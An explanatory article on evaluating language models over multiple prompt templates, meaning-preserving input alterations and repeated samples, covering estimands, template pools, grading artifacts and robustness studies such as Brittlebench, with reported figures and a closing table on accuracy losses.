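# Evaluating language models over many prompts, altered inputs and repeated samples

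## What one evaluation run leaves to chance

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text, called the prompt. Researchers test how well a model does at arithmetic, law or medicine with a benchmark, which is a list of questions or tasks, usually with known right answers. A script sends these to the model one by one, and the share it gets right is its score. Messing (2026) notes in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that decisions to deploy a model, safety standards and projections of AI's effect on the labour market rely on such scores.

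Benchmarks usually word each question in one fixed way, and many evaluators run the benchmark only once. The score would be somewhat different if they rephrased the instructions, shuffled the answer options or asked the same questions again. One remedy is to run the evaluation many times, varying the wording and option order at random, and combine the results. Doing this sensibly requires defining some terms and deciding what the combined score should mean.

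### One question and its variants

One item in a benchmark might be the multiple-choice question "Which planet is closest to the Sun? (A) Venus (B) Mercury (C) Mars (D) Earth." The evaluator inserts the item into a prompt template, a fixed instruction text with a gap for the item. The template might read "Answer the following question with a single letter" or "You are sitting a science exam. Give the letter of the correct option." These templates are paraphrases of each other, and the evaluator could reasonably use either.

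The item can also change. Someone could move Mercury to position (D), misspell "closest", or ask which planet orbits nearest to the Sun. The right answer is still Mercury, although its letter may differ. A change to the item that keeps the right answer the same is called an input augmentation.

The template and the altered item together determine the exact text that the model receives, but not its reply. A language model writes in small pieces. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece and then, in the usual set-up, picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the pick favours the most likely piece, and at temperature 0 the model should always take the most likely one. One answer to one exact input is therefore a random draw, and the differences between draws on identical input are called decoding noise.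 NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from an international network of nine countries and the European Union, warns that temperature 0 does not quite remove this noise, because outputs can still vary with, for instance, the way a provider groups requests into batches.

A run is one pass over the whole benchmark with one draw per item. Write Y(i, t, a, d) for the result on item i with template t, augmentation a and draw d, where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An ordinary run over N items computes

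(1/N) × Σ Y(i, t₀, a₀, dᵢ), summing over the items i,

where t₀ is whichever template the evaluator happened to write, a₀ is the item as printed, and dᵢ is the single answer that came back for item i. The sum averages over items. It contains one template and one form of each question, and the luck of each individual draw goes straight into the total.

### The marginal score

Now suppose someone picks an item at random, then a template, then an augmentation suited to that item, and takes one draw. The probability that the answer is right is the marginal score:

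μ = E[Y(i, t, a, d)],

with the expectation E running over all four arguments. To marginalise over a factor is to average it out because it is not the object of study. The word comes from tables of figures with the averages or totals written in the margins, and a small table shows the idea. Suppose the model's chances of getting the Mercury item right, after averaging over many draws, are these:

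| | Options as printed | Options reordered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Template 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

If both templates and both orders are equally likely, this item contributes 0.70 to the marginal score. An evaluator who uses only template 1 with the options as printed estimates 0.90, however many draws they take.

In statistics, an estimand is the quantity a study is meant to estimate. The term has a formal role in clinical trials, and *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) proposed an estimands framework for AI evaluation. The marginal score is one possible estimand. Another is the score under one fixed prompt, E[Y(i, t₀, a₀, d)], which averages over items and draws only. The fixed-prompt score is the useful one for a company whose product always wraps the user's question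 in the same instructions, because the marginal score includes templates the company will never use. The marginal score is also a poor fit for someone who wants to know the most a model can do. As NAAIMES points out, a model's performance under a prompt that suits it badly is weak evidence of what it could do with a better one. The case for the marginal score is strongest when the wording is arbitrary, either because users will phrase things in their own way or because a headline figure is reported for a benchmark and a model without specifying a template.

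An evaluator therefore has to decide which factors to average over. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) bases this decision on how the result is reported. If a result is reported without specifying a factor's level, and the levels are interchangeable, the factor is a "replicate" and the evaluator averages over it. Instruction wording and option order usually qualify. If the level is specified, the factor is a "protocol" and each level gets its own score. Li and Ni's example of a protocol is the number of solved examples in the prompt, since papers report "zero-shot" and "two-shot" accuracy separately. They scored models on the 2,365 test questions of ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice benchmark, under every combination of four instruction wordings and four option orders. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points with no solved examples but trailed it by 16.6 with two. Averaging the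 two settings gives Qwen2-1.5B a lead of 6.4 points, which hides the reversal. When in doubt, Li and Ni treat a factor as a protocol, because separating two settings that turn out to agree loses only some statistical power.

Messing makes a similar distinction and is more specific about templates. Variants should be averaged together only if they have the same task or rubric, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning requested and scoring method. For example, "Reply with one letter" and "think step by step, then reply" should not be averaged together because they request different amounts of reasoning.

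Evaluators must also decide whether a score should describe performance on only the questions in the benchmark or on the wider population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The two estimates may be nearly equal, but the estimate of generalized accuracy is more uncertain because it also depends on which questions happened to be chosen. Two models can therefore differ significantly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy.

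The expectation E needs a distribution over templates and augmentations, and nobody knows the true one. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) study a quantity closely related to the marginal score, the chance of success on a random question in a random wording, with the instructions held fixed. They acknowledge that the distribution of reasonable wordings is generally unknown, so they use a set of equally weighted paraphrases that GPT-4.1-mini wrote and other models checked. Their average is therefore over the sort of rewording that GPT-4.1-mini produces. Any marginal score similarly depends on the templates and alterations used, so a report of one should include the pool of templates and the recipe for altering items.

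### A system that votes is a different system

An evaluator can also use many draws to take a majority vote, which treats the most frequent answer to each item as the model's answer and grades only that one. The marginal score instead averages the grades of all the answers, so the vote is not a more precise version of it, although both are percentages and easy to confuse. The Mercury item above has a 0.70 chance of success per randomly chosen prompt and draw, so a vote over a large number of such answers would almost certainly be right, and the item would count as 1.

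Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that averaging over draws doesn't change the expected score, while majority voting or lowering the temperature does. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested GPT-4.1 with deterministic decoding on 989 school-level word problems from the benchmark GSM8K, each in several wordings. It scored 94.0% on the original wordings, 89.7% on average across all wordings, and 93.6% by majority vote across them. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. A user who types a problem once, in their own words, can expect something like 89.7% accuracy. The 93.6% applies only to a system that puts every problem to the model in several wordings and returns the most common answer.

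### The protocol in steps

An evaluation that randomises the template, the form of the item and the draw goes roughly as follows.

1. Fix the estimand before looking at any scores. Write down which factors will vary, which will stay put, and whether the items stand for themselves or for a larger population.
2. Draw templates at random from a pool of acceptable ones.
3. Alter the items, and check that each alteration leaves the right answer unchanged.
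4. Draw several answers to each exact input, and record the temperature, the model version and the provider.
5. Grade every answer, by matching it to a key where there is one and otherwise with human graders or a judge model (a language model that marks another's work). Decide in advance what an unreadable answer counts as.
6. Aggregate with the method that fits the estimand. For the marginal score this is the mean.
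7. Report the uncertainty, taking in every factor that the estimand averages over. Messing shows in simulations why this matters: error from the choice of prompt does not shrink as the number of items grows, so an interval that leaves it out becomes more misleading on a bigger benchmark.

Evaluating 500 items with four templates, two forms of each item and three draws takes 12,000 model calls, compared with 500 for a single run.

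Much of this is now official advice. NAAIMES advises evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring, run several trials per item, document how they combine the trials, and report standard errors or intervals. It also notes that the mean across trials, the majority of N trials, and pass@k (whether at least one of k attempts succeeds) measure different things. Its advice on prompt wording is mostly about tuning prompts on a separate set of items, and a tuned prompt's score is a different estimand from the average over a random pool of prompts.

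### An early example from forecasting

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) already included nearly all of these parts in an experiment in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They wanted a way to find a model's faults when nobody has the right answers. Forecasts of future events are a natural case, because a forecast may be impossible to grade today, but two forecasts of the same event should agree. If they don't, at least one of them is wrong.

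They took 104 forecasting questions, had GPT-4 write three paraphrases of each, and removed the invalid ones by hand, which gave four phrasings per question. They put every phrasing to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 in the same template, which asked for a probability and included a worked example about China's carbon emissions. They drew three answers to each phrasing at temperature 0, for a total of 1,248 calls per model, and six at temperature 0.5. They discarded any answer without a readable number and took the median of the rest, which a single outlier barely affects.

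Y here is a probability. For each question, they measured disagreement as the highest of the four medians minus the lowest, and they counted a gap above 0.2 as a strong violation.

| Model | Temperature | Draws per phrasing | Strong violations | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0 | 3 | 30.8% | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.5 | 6 | 22.1% | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 3 | 12.5% | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | 0.5 | 6 | 14.4% | 0.13 |

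GPT-4's two rows differ by only two questions out of 104 (13 against 15). GPT-3.5-turbo's drop is larger, but the temperature and the number of draws changed together, so we cannot tell from the table which was responsible.

Gaps like these could arise from decoding noise alone. To check, Fluri and colleagues reran the experiment, repeating the same question word for word instead of using four phrasings. Strong violations fell to 6%, from around 30% with paraphrases. They conclude that randomness accounts for less than 20% of the strong violations. The comparison is good because only the wording differs, but the plotted control results cover only GPT-3.5-turbo, so the conclusion is less secure for GPT-4.

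Some of the variation that remains after subtracting the randomness can also come from paraphrases that change a question's meaning, rather than from sensitivity to wording. In one published example, three phrasings ask whether armed conflict between the United States and China will cause at least 100 deaths, fatalities or lives lost before 2050. The fourth asks about 100 "casualties", which commonly includes the wounded, so a sound forecaster could give it a higher probability. Fluri and colleagues concede that some flawed paraphrases may have got past their manual check.

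They randomised everything except the template. They tried two other templates, one telling the model to work out the opposite question first and one telling it to restate the question in a standard form, and GPT-3.5-turbo's strong violations at temperature 0 rose to 41.3% and 37.5% respectively. But those templates change the task, so by Li and Ni's rule they are separate protocols and should not be averaged with the original.

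Newer models have long since replaced both models in this experiment, and its percentages don't describe current ones. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) reports a more recent result for repeated questions. A forecasting system built on GPT-5.4 was run five times on each of 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and the forecasts for a question had an average standard deviation of 0.041. The test didn't include paraphrased questions, so it has no matching figure for the effect of rewording.

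Faghih and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of rewording a question with the effect of resampling the answer. They gave four models questions with known answers from three benchmarks, using seven wordings of each question and sampling five answers per wording at temperature 0.7. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs, two answers differed in correctness more often when they came from different wordings than when they came from the same one. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this happened 17.2% of the time across wordings and 6.6% within a wording. The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on the factual benchmark SimpleQA, where the model got only about 1% of questions right, so there were few correct answers for rewording to change.

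## Drawing prompt templates at random

Most benchmarks come with a single instruction template, so an evaluator who wants to randomise the template first needs a pool of alternatives.

### Building and checking a pool

People can write templates by hand, ask a language model to reword an existing "seed" template, or have it write new ones from a description of the task. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5-Turbo to produce about 200 templates for each of 25 tasks. Ten tasks came from LMENTRY, a set of simple language exercises such as writing a word without a given letter, and fifteen came from BIG-bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems.

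They generated templates in three ways. The simplest was to ask the model to rephrase a seed template. The second was to ask it to describe the task and then write templates for it. The third was more gradual and used three calls: the model described the task from the seed, inferred an instruction from example inputs and answers, and then turned the instruction and examples into a template. An annotator then read every template and removed the bad ones. The table gives the share that remained.

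| Method | LMENTRY | BIG-bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase a seed | 88.5% | 85.4% |
| Describe the task, then write | 96.0% | 81.3% |
| Three separate calls | 78.8% | 85.9% |
| All methods | 90.0% | 84.5% |

No method was best on both benchmarks. A second annotator checked 375 of the templates and agreed with the first on 95% of those for LMENTRY and 92% of those for BIG-bench Hard. These figures slightly overstate the reliability of the process, because two people who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. After correcting for chance, agreement on BIG-bench Hard was only 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the annotators often disagreed about which templates were bad.

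The methods also produced different numbers of templates. More than half of the valid LMENTRY templates (1,234 of 2,186) came from the method of describing the task first and then writing templates. A uniform draw from that pool would favour this method's style simply because it produced the most templates. To avoid this, an evaluator can first pick a method at random and then pick one of its templates at random.

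Hand-written pools are usually much smaller. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores models on how novel their descriptions of alien creatures are, compared its baseline prompt with five rewordings. The rewordings swap "imagine" for "picture" or "envision", and "creature" for "organism" or "living being". Five prompts are easy to check carefully, but they cover only a few of the ways to phrase the request.

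Judge models can do much of the checking. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes a strict version of this for the 285 prompts of ProtectionBench, which test whether a model attends first to a living subject or to an object. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each prompt once, under instructions to keep all the facts and the order of the options and to add no hazards or moral rules. GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash then separately compared each rewrite with the original, judging whether the meaning was the same, the task's constraints were intact, the English was natural, and the wording had really changed. The evaluators excluded a rewrite if either judge rejected it on any criterion, and 262 of the 285 passed. They did not repair rejected rewrites or use the tested models' answers in the selection.

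Such automatic checks can work well. Faghih and colleagues had people review 1,072 pairs of original and reworded questions, and the reviewers agreed with the judge models on 97–98% of them. However, those checks were on reworded questions, and a template must meet further requirements.

### What the templates must have in common

All the templates in a pool have to measure the same thing, so Messing requires that the task, answer format and scoring stay constant. One of Messing's five templates for MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, broke this condition because it lacked the instruction to answer with a letter. Many of the responses ran on until they hit the length limit. Messing excluded the template and calculated that keeping it and marking the cut-off responses wrong would have raised the share of error due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

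A sensible template can also produce responses that the scorer misreads. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, gave five small open models 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, under five templates. Their scorer read only the first character of each response. This worked for four of the templates, where accuracy averaged 79.6%. The fifth asked for step-by-step reasoning, so responses began with words like "Let" or "Looking", and accuracy fell to 14.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Searching the same responses for phrases such as "the correct answer is" raised accuracy to 75.5%.

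Before any large run, the evaluator can quickly check the scorer by reading some raw outputs from each template and seeing whether it extracts the answer a person would. If it doesn't, the evaluator should fix the scorer or drop the template. Averaging over more templates won't help, because the error is systematic.

### Sampling from the pool

An evaluator can draw a few templates and run the whole benchmark with each, which shows how much the score varies between templates. Alternatively, they can draw a new template for every item. This takes no more compute than a run with a single template and prevents one unlucky template from affecting the whole score, but the evaluator learns little about how any particular template performed.

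Mizrahi and colleagues drew a new template at random for each item when testing four OpenAI models, because running every template would have been too expensive. They repeated the procedure 20 times on each LMENTRY task and averaged the results. In 72.5% of cases, the model scored higher with the benchmark's original instructions than this average. For davinci, the oldest model, the original instructions scored 21 points higher on average. The published template is therefore a poor substitute for a randomly drawn one. Its wording may have been in the models' training data, or the benchmark's creators may have settled on a wording that worked.

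Drawing a template for each item also makes sense because a single template is rarely the best or the worst on every example. Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), found this in tests of four models from two families. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between template and example, meaning that a wording helped on some examples and hurt on others. A template's lead on twenty items may therefore be due to those particular items.

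### Model rankings under different templates

The main experiment by Mizrahi and colleagues covered about 6.5 million instances, each consisting of one model answering one item under one template. The whole study used 20 models and 39 tasks. Sixteen of the models were open, with between 80 million and 15 billion parameters, and included Flan-T5, Alpaca and Falcon. The other four were OpenAI models.

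The question was whether different templates would rank the models in the same order. To measure this they used Kendall's W. Suppose m templates each rank n models from 1 to n. Add up the ranks that model i receives and call the total Rᵢ, and let R̄ be the average of these totals. Then

W = 12 × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n)), summing over the models i.

If all the templates rank the models in the same order, some models get only low ranks and others only high ones, so the rank totals are far apart and W is 1. If the orders differ widely, the totals are similar and W is close to 0. For example, suppose two templates rank three models. If both give the order A, B, C, the totals are 2, 4 and 6 and W is 1. If one swaps A and B, the totals are 3, 3 and 6 and W is 0.75. If one reverses the whole order, every total is 4 and W is 0.

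On the ten LMENTRY tasks, W was between 0.27 and 0.54, so a model's rank depended heavily on the template. Rankings were more consistent on the fifteen BIG-bench Hard tasks, where W was between 0.63 and 0.87. On one of these, T0pp came first out of 11 models under one template and ninth under another. In 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of templates put most pairs of models in opposite orders.

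That last result is less serious than it sounds. The 175 templates form over 15,000 pairs, so the most discordant pair is bound to be extreme. Each template's scores also come from only 100 items, few enough for closely matched models to swap ranks by chance. The W values avoid the first problem because they use all the templates, but they share the second.

Some of the effects are too large to be luck. When Mizrahi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to compare the length of two words and say which was longer, it scored 4%, but it scored 70% when the words were in quotation marks. Guessing between the two words would score about 50%, so the 4% seems to come more from a mismatch between the model's answers and the scoring script than from ignorance. Mizrahi and colleagues suspected an error in LMENTRY's script on a different task, and on the BIG-bench tasks they counted an answer as right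 only if it matched the key exactly.

To see how much the manual filtering mattered, they also ranked the models with and without the rejected templates. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. When they ranked models by average score, τ was 0.978 on LMENTRY and 0.983 on BIG-bench Hard, excluding the task with the suspect script. They concluded that checking templates by hand may not be necessary.

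That is reasonable for ranking models with a pool of around 200 templates, of which 10 to 16% are bad. A bad template probably lowers most models' scores together, which leaves their order unchanged. But bad templates may still distort the scores themselves, and they may matter more in a small pool. In Messing's pool of five templates, the single faulty one would have dominated the error. Reading every template in a pool that small takes only minutes.

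### Is the sensitivity in the model or in the grading?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from crude grading. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates that GPT-4o had paraphrased from the originals. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral), and the other three were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

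For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method they examined was log-likelihood scoring. The evaluator counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice, and the model doesn't write an answer. They compared this with letting the model answer freely. A judge model then received the question, the right answer and the model's response, and decided whether the two answers matched.

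On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the 12 templates was 0.28 under log-likelihood scoring and 0.005 with the judge model. Rankings were also more stable with the judge model. The next table shows the average Spearman correlation between the rankings of the four open models under different templates, where 1 means the same order every time.

| Benchmark | Log-likelihood scoring | Judge model |
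|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

A carefully designed scorer, whether a judge model or a rule-based grader, removes most of the problem. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, a rule-based grader that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judge's (0.96 for both).

Two things complicate Hua and colleagues' result. Their templates vary the answer format as well as the wording, for instance by labelling options with numbers instead of letters. Under a rigid scorer this breaks Messing's condition, so a better pool of templates wouldn't have had some of the spread they removed. Their comparison also changes how the model answers as well as how it is scored. The judge model grades text that the model wrote, while log-likelihood scoring uses no written answer, so the model may have chosen differently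 in the two set-ups. Karmakar and Chatterjee's repair is clearer evidence for a grading effect, because they regraded the same responses.

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, offer a possible explanation for why log-likelihood scoring can be so erratic. Many studies use minimal templates that don't state the task or list the permitted labels. These templates don't indicate that a label should come next, so the model gives every label a tiny probability and their ranking is close to random. The researchers compared ten minimal templates with ten that contained full instructions. For the base version of Llama-3.1 8B on MMLU, accuracy averaged 43.6% with a standard deviation of 14.4 points under the minimal templates, and 57.0% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points under full instructions.

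Full instructions didn't always help. On AG News, a set of news articles to sort by topic, every base model tested did worse with full instructions than with minimal templates under the same kind of scoring. So vague templates explain part of the sensitivity, and some of the rest depends on the dataset and the model.

The wording of the options can also cause poor grading. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reworded right and wrong options separately and found that in a substantial share of apparent errors on multiple-choice tests, the model had learned the answer but gave too little probability to the benchmark's wording of it.

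### What remains under good grading

Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, using one model per benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, at least one template changed the outcome. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, only 52% of questions had a consistent result. The 27% overstates how often any two templates disagree, because one differing answer out of twelve makes a question inconsistent, and even deterministic decoding leaves a little noise. But a rigid scorer can't explain the inconsistency, since people graded these answers.

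This is compatible with the very small standard deviations in average accuracy, because a template that turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right leaves the average unchanged. Hua and colleagues make a good case that average scores and rankings are steadier than earlier work suggested. Their case is much weaker for individual questions, so anyone studying particular failures of a model should check that they recur under other templates.

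Changing the prompt generally has little effect on newer models' average accuracy. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts: the question alone, the question with instructions to act as an expert instructor and work through set steps, and the question with an instruction to answer with only a letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. For both models, statistical tests showed that any difference between prompts was under 2 percentage points.

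The stability is impressive because these prompts differ by more than a paraphrase, but GPT-5 missed only about a dozen questions, which leaves little room for a prompt to make a difference. The two smallest models, which scored around 60%, showed no significant differences either, but their results were too noisy to demonstrate equivalence. One of them had earlier appeared very sensitive to the prompt on a separate test of 77 questions, where its score ranged from 53.2% to 70.1%. On the larger set, its score stayed between 61.7% and 63.2%. Some reports of prompt sensitivity on small benchmarks may also be false alarms.

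*CombEval* (2026) compared two wordings of the same counting problems, after using a solver to verify that both had the same structure. The models were about equally accurate on each wording. However, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash got clearly fewer problems right in both wordings than in a single wording. For GPT-5.5 the difference was only 0.76%. Decoding noise would also produce a gap, because a model can get the same problem right once and wrong the next time. The gap is therefore an upper limit on the effect of rewording.

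The trend isn't uniform. In *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), paraphrasing the questions lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by at most 0.38 points on average but lowered GPT-5's, with reasoning set to minimal, by 5.66. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared ten models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on the four templates that suited their scorer and found no consistent relation between size and sensitivity. On ARC-Challenge, the gap between the best and worst template was 4.6 points for Phi-4-mini and 56.8 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. The DeepSeek model is trained to reason before answering, so the first-character scorer may well be the cause again. One of the four templates also includes solved examples, which makes it a separate protocol by Li and Ni's rule.

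The effect of wording looks less settled for open-ended tasks. On *AlienBench*, the average score of Mistral Large 4, the model that moved furthest from the baseline on average, ranged from 5.16 to 7.97 depending on the wording. Each model wrote only ten responses per wording, so part of this variation is decoding noise. But the task has no answer key, so misreading one can't explain the variation, and it is plausible that "organism" and "creature" lead models to imagine different things. Behavioural tests are not always this sensitive to wording. In the ProtectionBench check, four models showed no statistically reliable shift in whether they put the living subject first.

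The largest swings in the older literature came in large part from scorers that couldn't parse the answers and templates that lacked instructions. With those problems fixed, strong models' accuracy on questions with clear answers usually changes by a point or two at most. Individual answers and some scores on open-ended tasks still change, and those changes come from the model.

Using a judge model to fix the grading introduces another template, the one that instructs the judge. In Hua and colleagues' study, the judge was given the right answer, which made grading easier, and swapping Gemini 2.0 Flash for GPT-4o-mini on ARC-Challenge hardly changed the results. Judging is harder without an answer key. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rewording a judge's instructions can change its verdicts and, in some settings, reverse the ranking of the models under test. *JudgeSense*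 (2026) measures the effect of rewording on 880 items, each judged under two equivalent instructions, and notes that a judge also gives inconsistent verdicts on identical prompts. An evaluator using a judge model should therefore draw the judge's template from a pool as well, and repeat some judgements with identical prompts to estimate how much of the disagreement is noise.

### Whose wordings does a pool represent?

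A model's average score on templates drawn at random from a pool is an unbiased estimate of its average score over the whole pool. How much that average matters depends on who would write such templates.

If the worry is that a benchmark result depends on how one research team phrased the instructions, the relevant population is the templates that other competent teams might have written. Rewordings by a language model seem a fair substitute, and some evidence supports this. Mizrahi and colleagues repeated their ranking analysis on 14 tasks from BIG-bench Lite, with 7 to 12 templates per task that other researchers had written by hand after the models' training. W ranged from 0.32 to 0.91, so rankings varied across hand-written templates too. The tasks were different, though, so this doesn't directly compare the two kinds of template.

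The case for drawing templates at random is much weaker if the aim is to predict how a model will serve the public. People write single requests rather than templates, often with typos, missing context or several questions run together. Romanou and colleagues warn that paraphrases by a language model may make questions easier, because the model standardises the language. Language models can also produce wordings that nobody would use. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026), a model told to substitute synonyms turned Maslow's "Hierarchy of needs" into "Ladder of necessities". A pool of templates can therefore include some wordings that are too tidy, which push scores up, and others that are too strange, which push them down.

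*Say It Another Way* (2025) tries to bring paraphrases closer to real usage by controlling the type of change. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 make one specified kind of edit at a time, such as changing a preposition, with explicit instructions to change nothing else. An evaluator can then state exactly which kinds of variation the pool contains. To calculate an expected score for users, the evaluator would also need to know how often users vary their wording in each of these ways.

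The best source of templates is a sample of real requests for the task, which companies with a deployed product may have and outside evaluators usually don't. Without one, an evaluator can at least build the pool from several sources, such as two different language models and a few people, and report the average for each source separately. If the averages are close, the choice of source probably matters little. If they are far apart, generating more templates won't show which is right. A thousand extra templates from GPT-4o would give a more precise score for GPT-4o's style of instruction, but that score might not be any closer to the one users would see.

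## Altering the test questions without changing their meaning

Many evaluators alter the test questions as well as the instructions, because real users misspell words, paste in stray characters and phrase things in their own way.

### Kinds of alteration

The table applies the common kinds to the Mercury question.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Typos | "Which plnaet is closset to the Sun?" |
| Spacing | "Which pla net is closest    to the Sun?" |
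| Padding | Five quotation marks before the question and five after it |
| Added context | "I'm really nervous about this test. Which planet is closest to the Sun?" |
| Rewording | "Which planet orbits nearest to the Sun?" |
| Reordering options | Mercury moves from (B) to (D) |

A model reads text in small pieces. "Planet" may be a single familiar piece, while "plnaet" breaks into several unusual ones, so a change that a person barely notices can give the model quite different input. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) lists 68 such changes and provides software that applies them one at a time. Changes that don't need a language model are applied reproducibly. Tran points out that two studies may use "typos" to mean different edits, which makes their results hard to compare.

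Reordering the answer options can have a large effect on accuracy, even though it changes no words. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) put the right answer at (A) for every question, then at (B) for every question, and so on. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, accuracy varied by 4 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Llama-3.1 405B and Llama-3.1 70B could look almost equal (70.5% and 69.5%) or far apart (75% and 63%), depending on the order. This is a severe test, because a model that favours (A) gains on every question when (A) is always right. Shuffling the options separately for each question mixes gains and losses within a single run.

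*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) also found that reordering was the most disruptive change. Across four models and six datasets, the average consistency of the answers was 0.407 after reordering, 0.913 after paraphrasing and 0.927 after spelling noise. Some of the datasets ask about beliefs and values, where there is no right answer.

### Checking that the right answer survives

An alteration is valid if the right answer stays the same and a reader can still work it out from the altered text alone. The simplest safeguard is to protect the parts of the question that determine the answer. The typo function in Brittlebench does not change equations, and Tran's function for deleting common words keeps question words, negations and logical terms.

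The altered questions then have to be checked. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, had a judge model decide whether a reader who had never seen the original would reach the same answer. Under this test, "30 minutes" can become "half an hour", but "8 days" cannot become "72 hours". The reader must not have seen the original, because someone comparing two versions side by side can fill in missing information without noticing.

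Even so, some doubtful items may have got through. One example from Thakur and colleagues is a word problem about the total thickness of four books. The altered version breaks it into a series of smaller questions, and the model Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information. The published excerpt of that version contains none of the measurements. If the full version doesn't either, Phi-4 was right. This kind of change turned 48.9% of previously correct answers into incorrect ones, more than any other kind in the study, and Thakur and colleagues did not have humans check the judge.

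A judge therefore needs testing too. Tran tested one by including changes that deliberately alter the content. The judge labelled 15% of these as having the same meaning, compared with 67% of the changes that should preserve meaning. Tran also measured how many characters had changed, since a judge could score well by approving nearly identical texts. But the test used only six source texts, and the judge made at least one odd decision when it accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France".

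Romanou and colleagues did a larger check on the four word-level changes most likely to damage meaning. Three experts reviewed 35 items for each benchmark and type of change. GPT-5 then judged 2,400 pairs of original and altered questions and found five in which the question could no longer be reliably answered. If 0.2% of items are broken, they can explain at most a 0.2-point drop in accuracy. The true rate may be higher, however, because the reviewers and GPT-5 saw both versions.

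An altered question can be valid and still be harder than the original. Kostić and colleagues replaced words with synonyms throughout MMLU, including technical terms in the answer options. "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit", which might make a psychology student hesitate too. Accuracy fell by 7.7 points on average across 23 models, compared with 1.6 points when they changed only the sentence structure.

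Rewording can also make an item easier. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* found that paraphrasing only the correct option inflates scores by 5 to 9 points, so an evaluator should paraphrase either all the options or none. Some changes, such as replacing the correct option with "None of these", keep a right answer available but change the task. The model then has to reject every other option, which is harder than recognising the right one. In *LANTERN* (2026), this replacement lowered scores more than any other change to the options.

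### How much each kind of change costs

Brittlebench is the broadest comparison of these changes. Romanou and colleagues applied 15 of them to six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, GPQA, MathQA (mathematics) and LogiQA (logic). They also tested two of the models on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and GSM8K, making eight benchmarks in all. The 15 changes fall into four groups:

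- **Word-level:** typos, deleted common words, spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces, merged words and split words.
- **Padding:** quotation marks, spaces or new lines at both ends.
- **Added context:** a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrase:** new vocabulary, new sentence structure or free rewording.

The next table shows the largest loss within each group, in percentage points, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks. The prompts contained no solved examples. The last row, calculated from the separate results, instead shows the average over every change in the group and all eight models.

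| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
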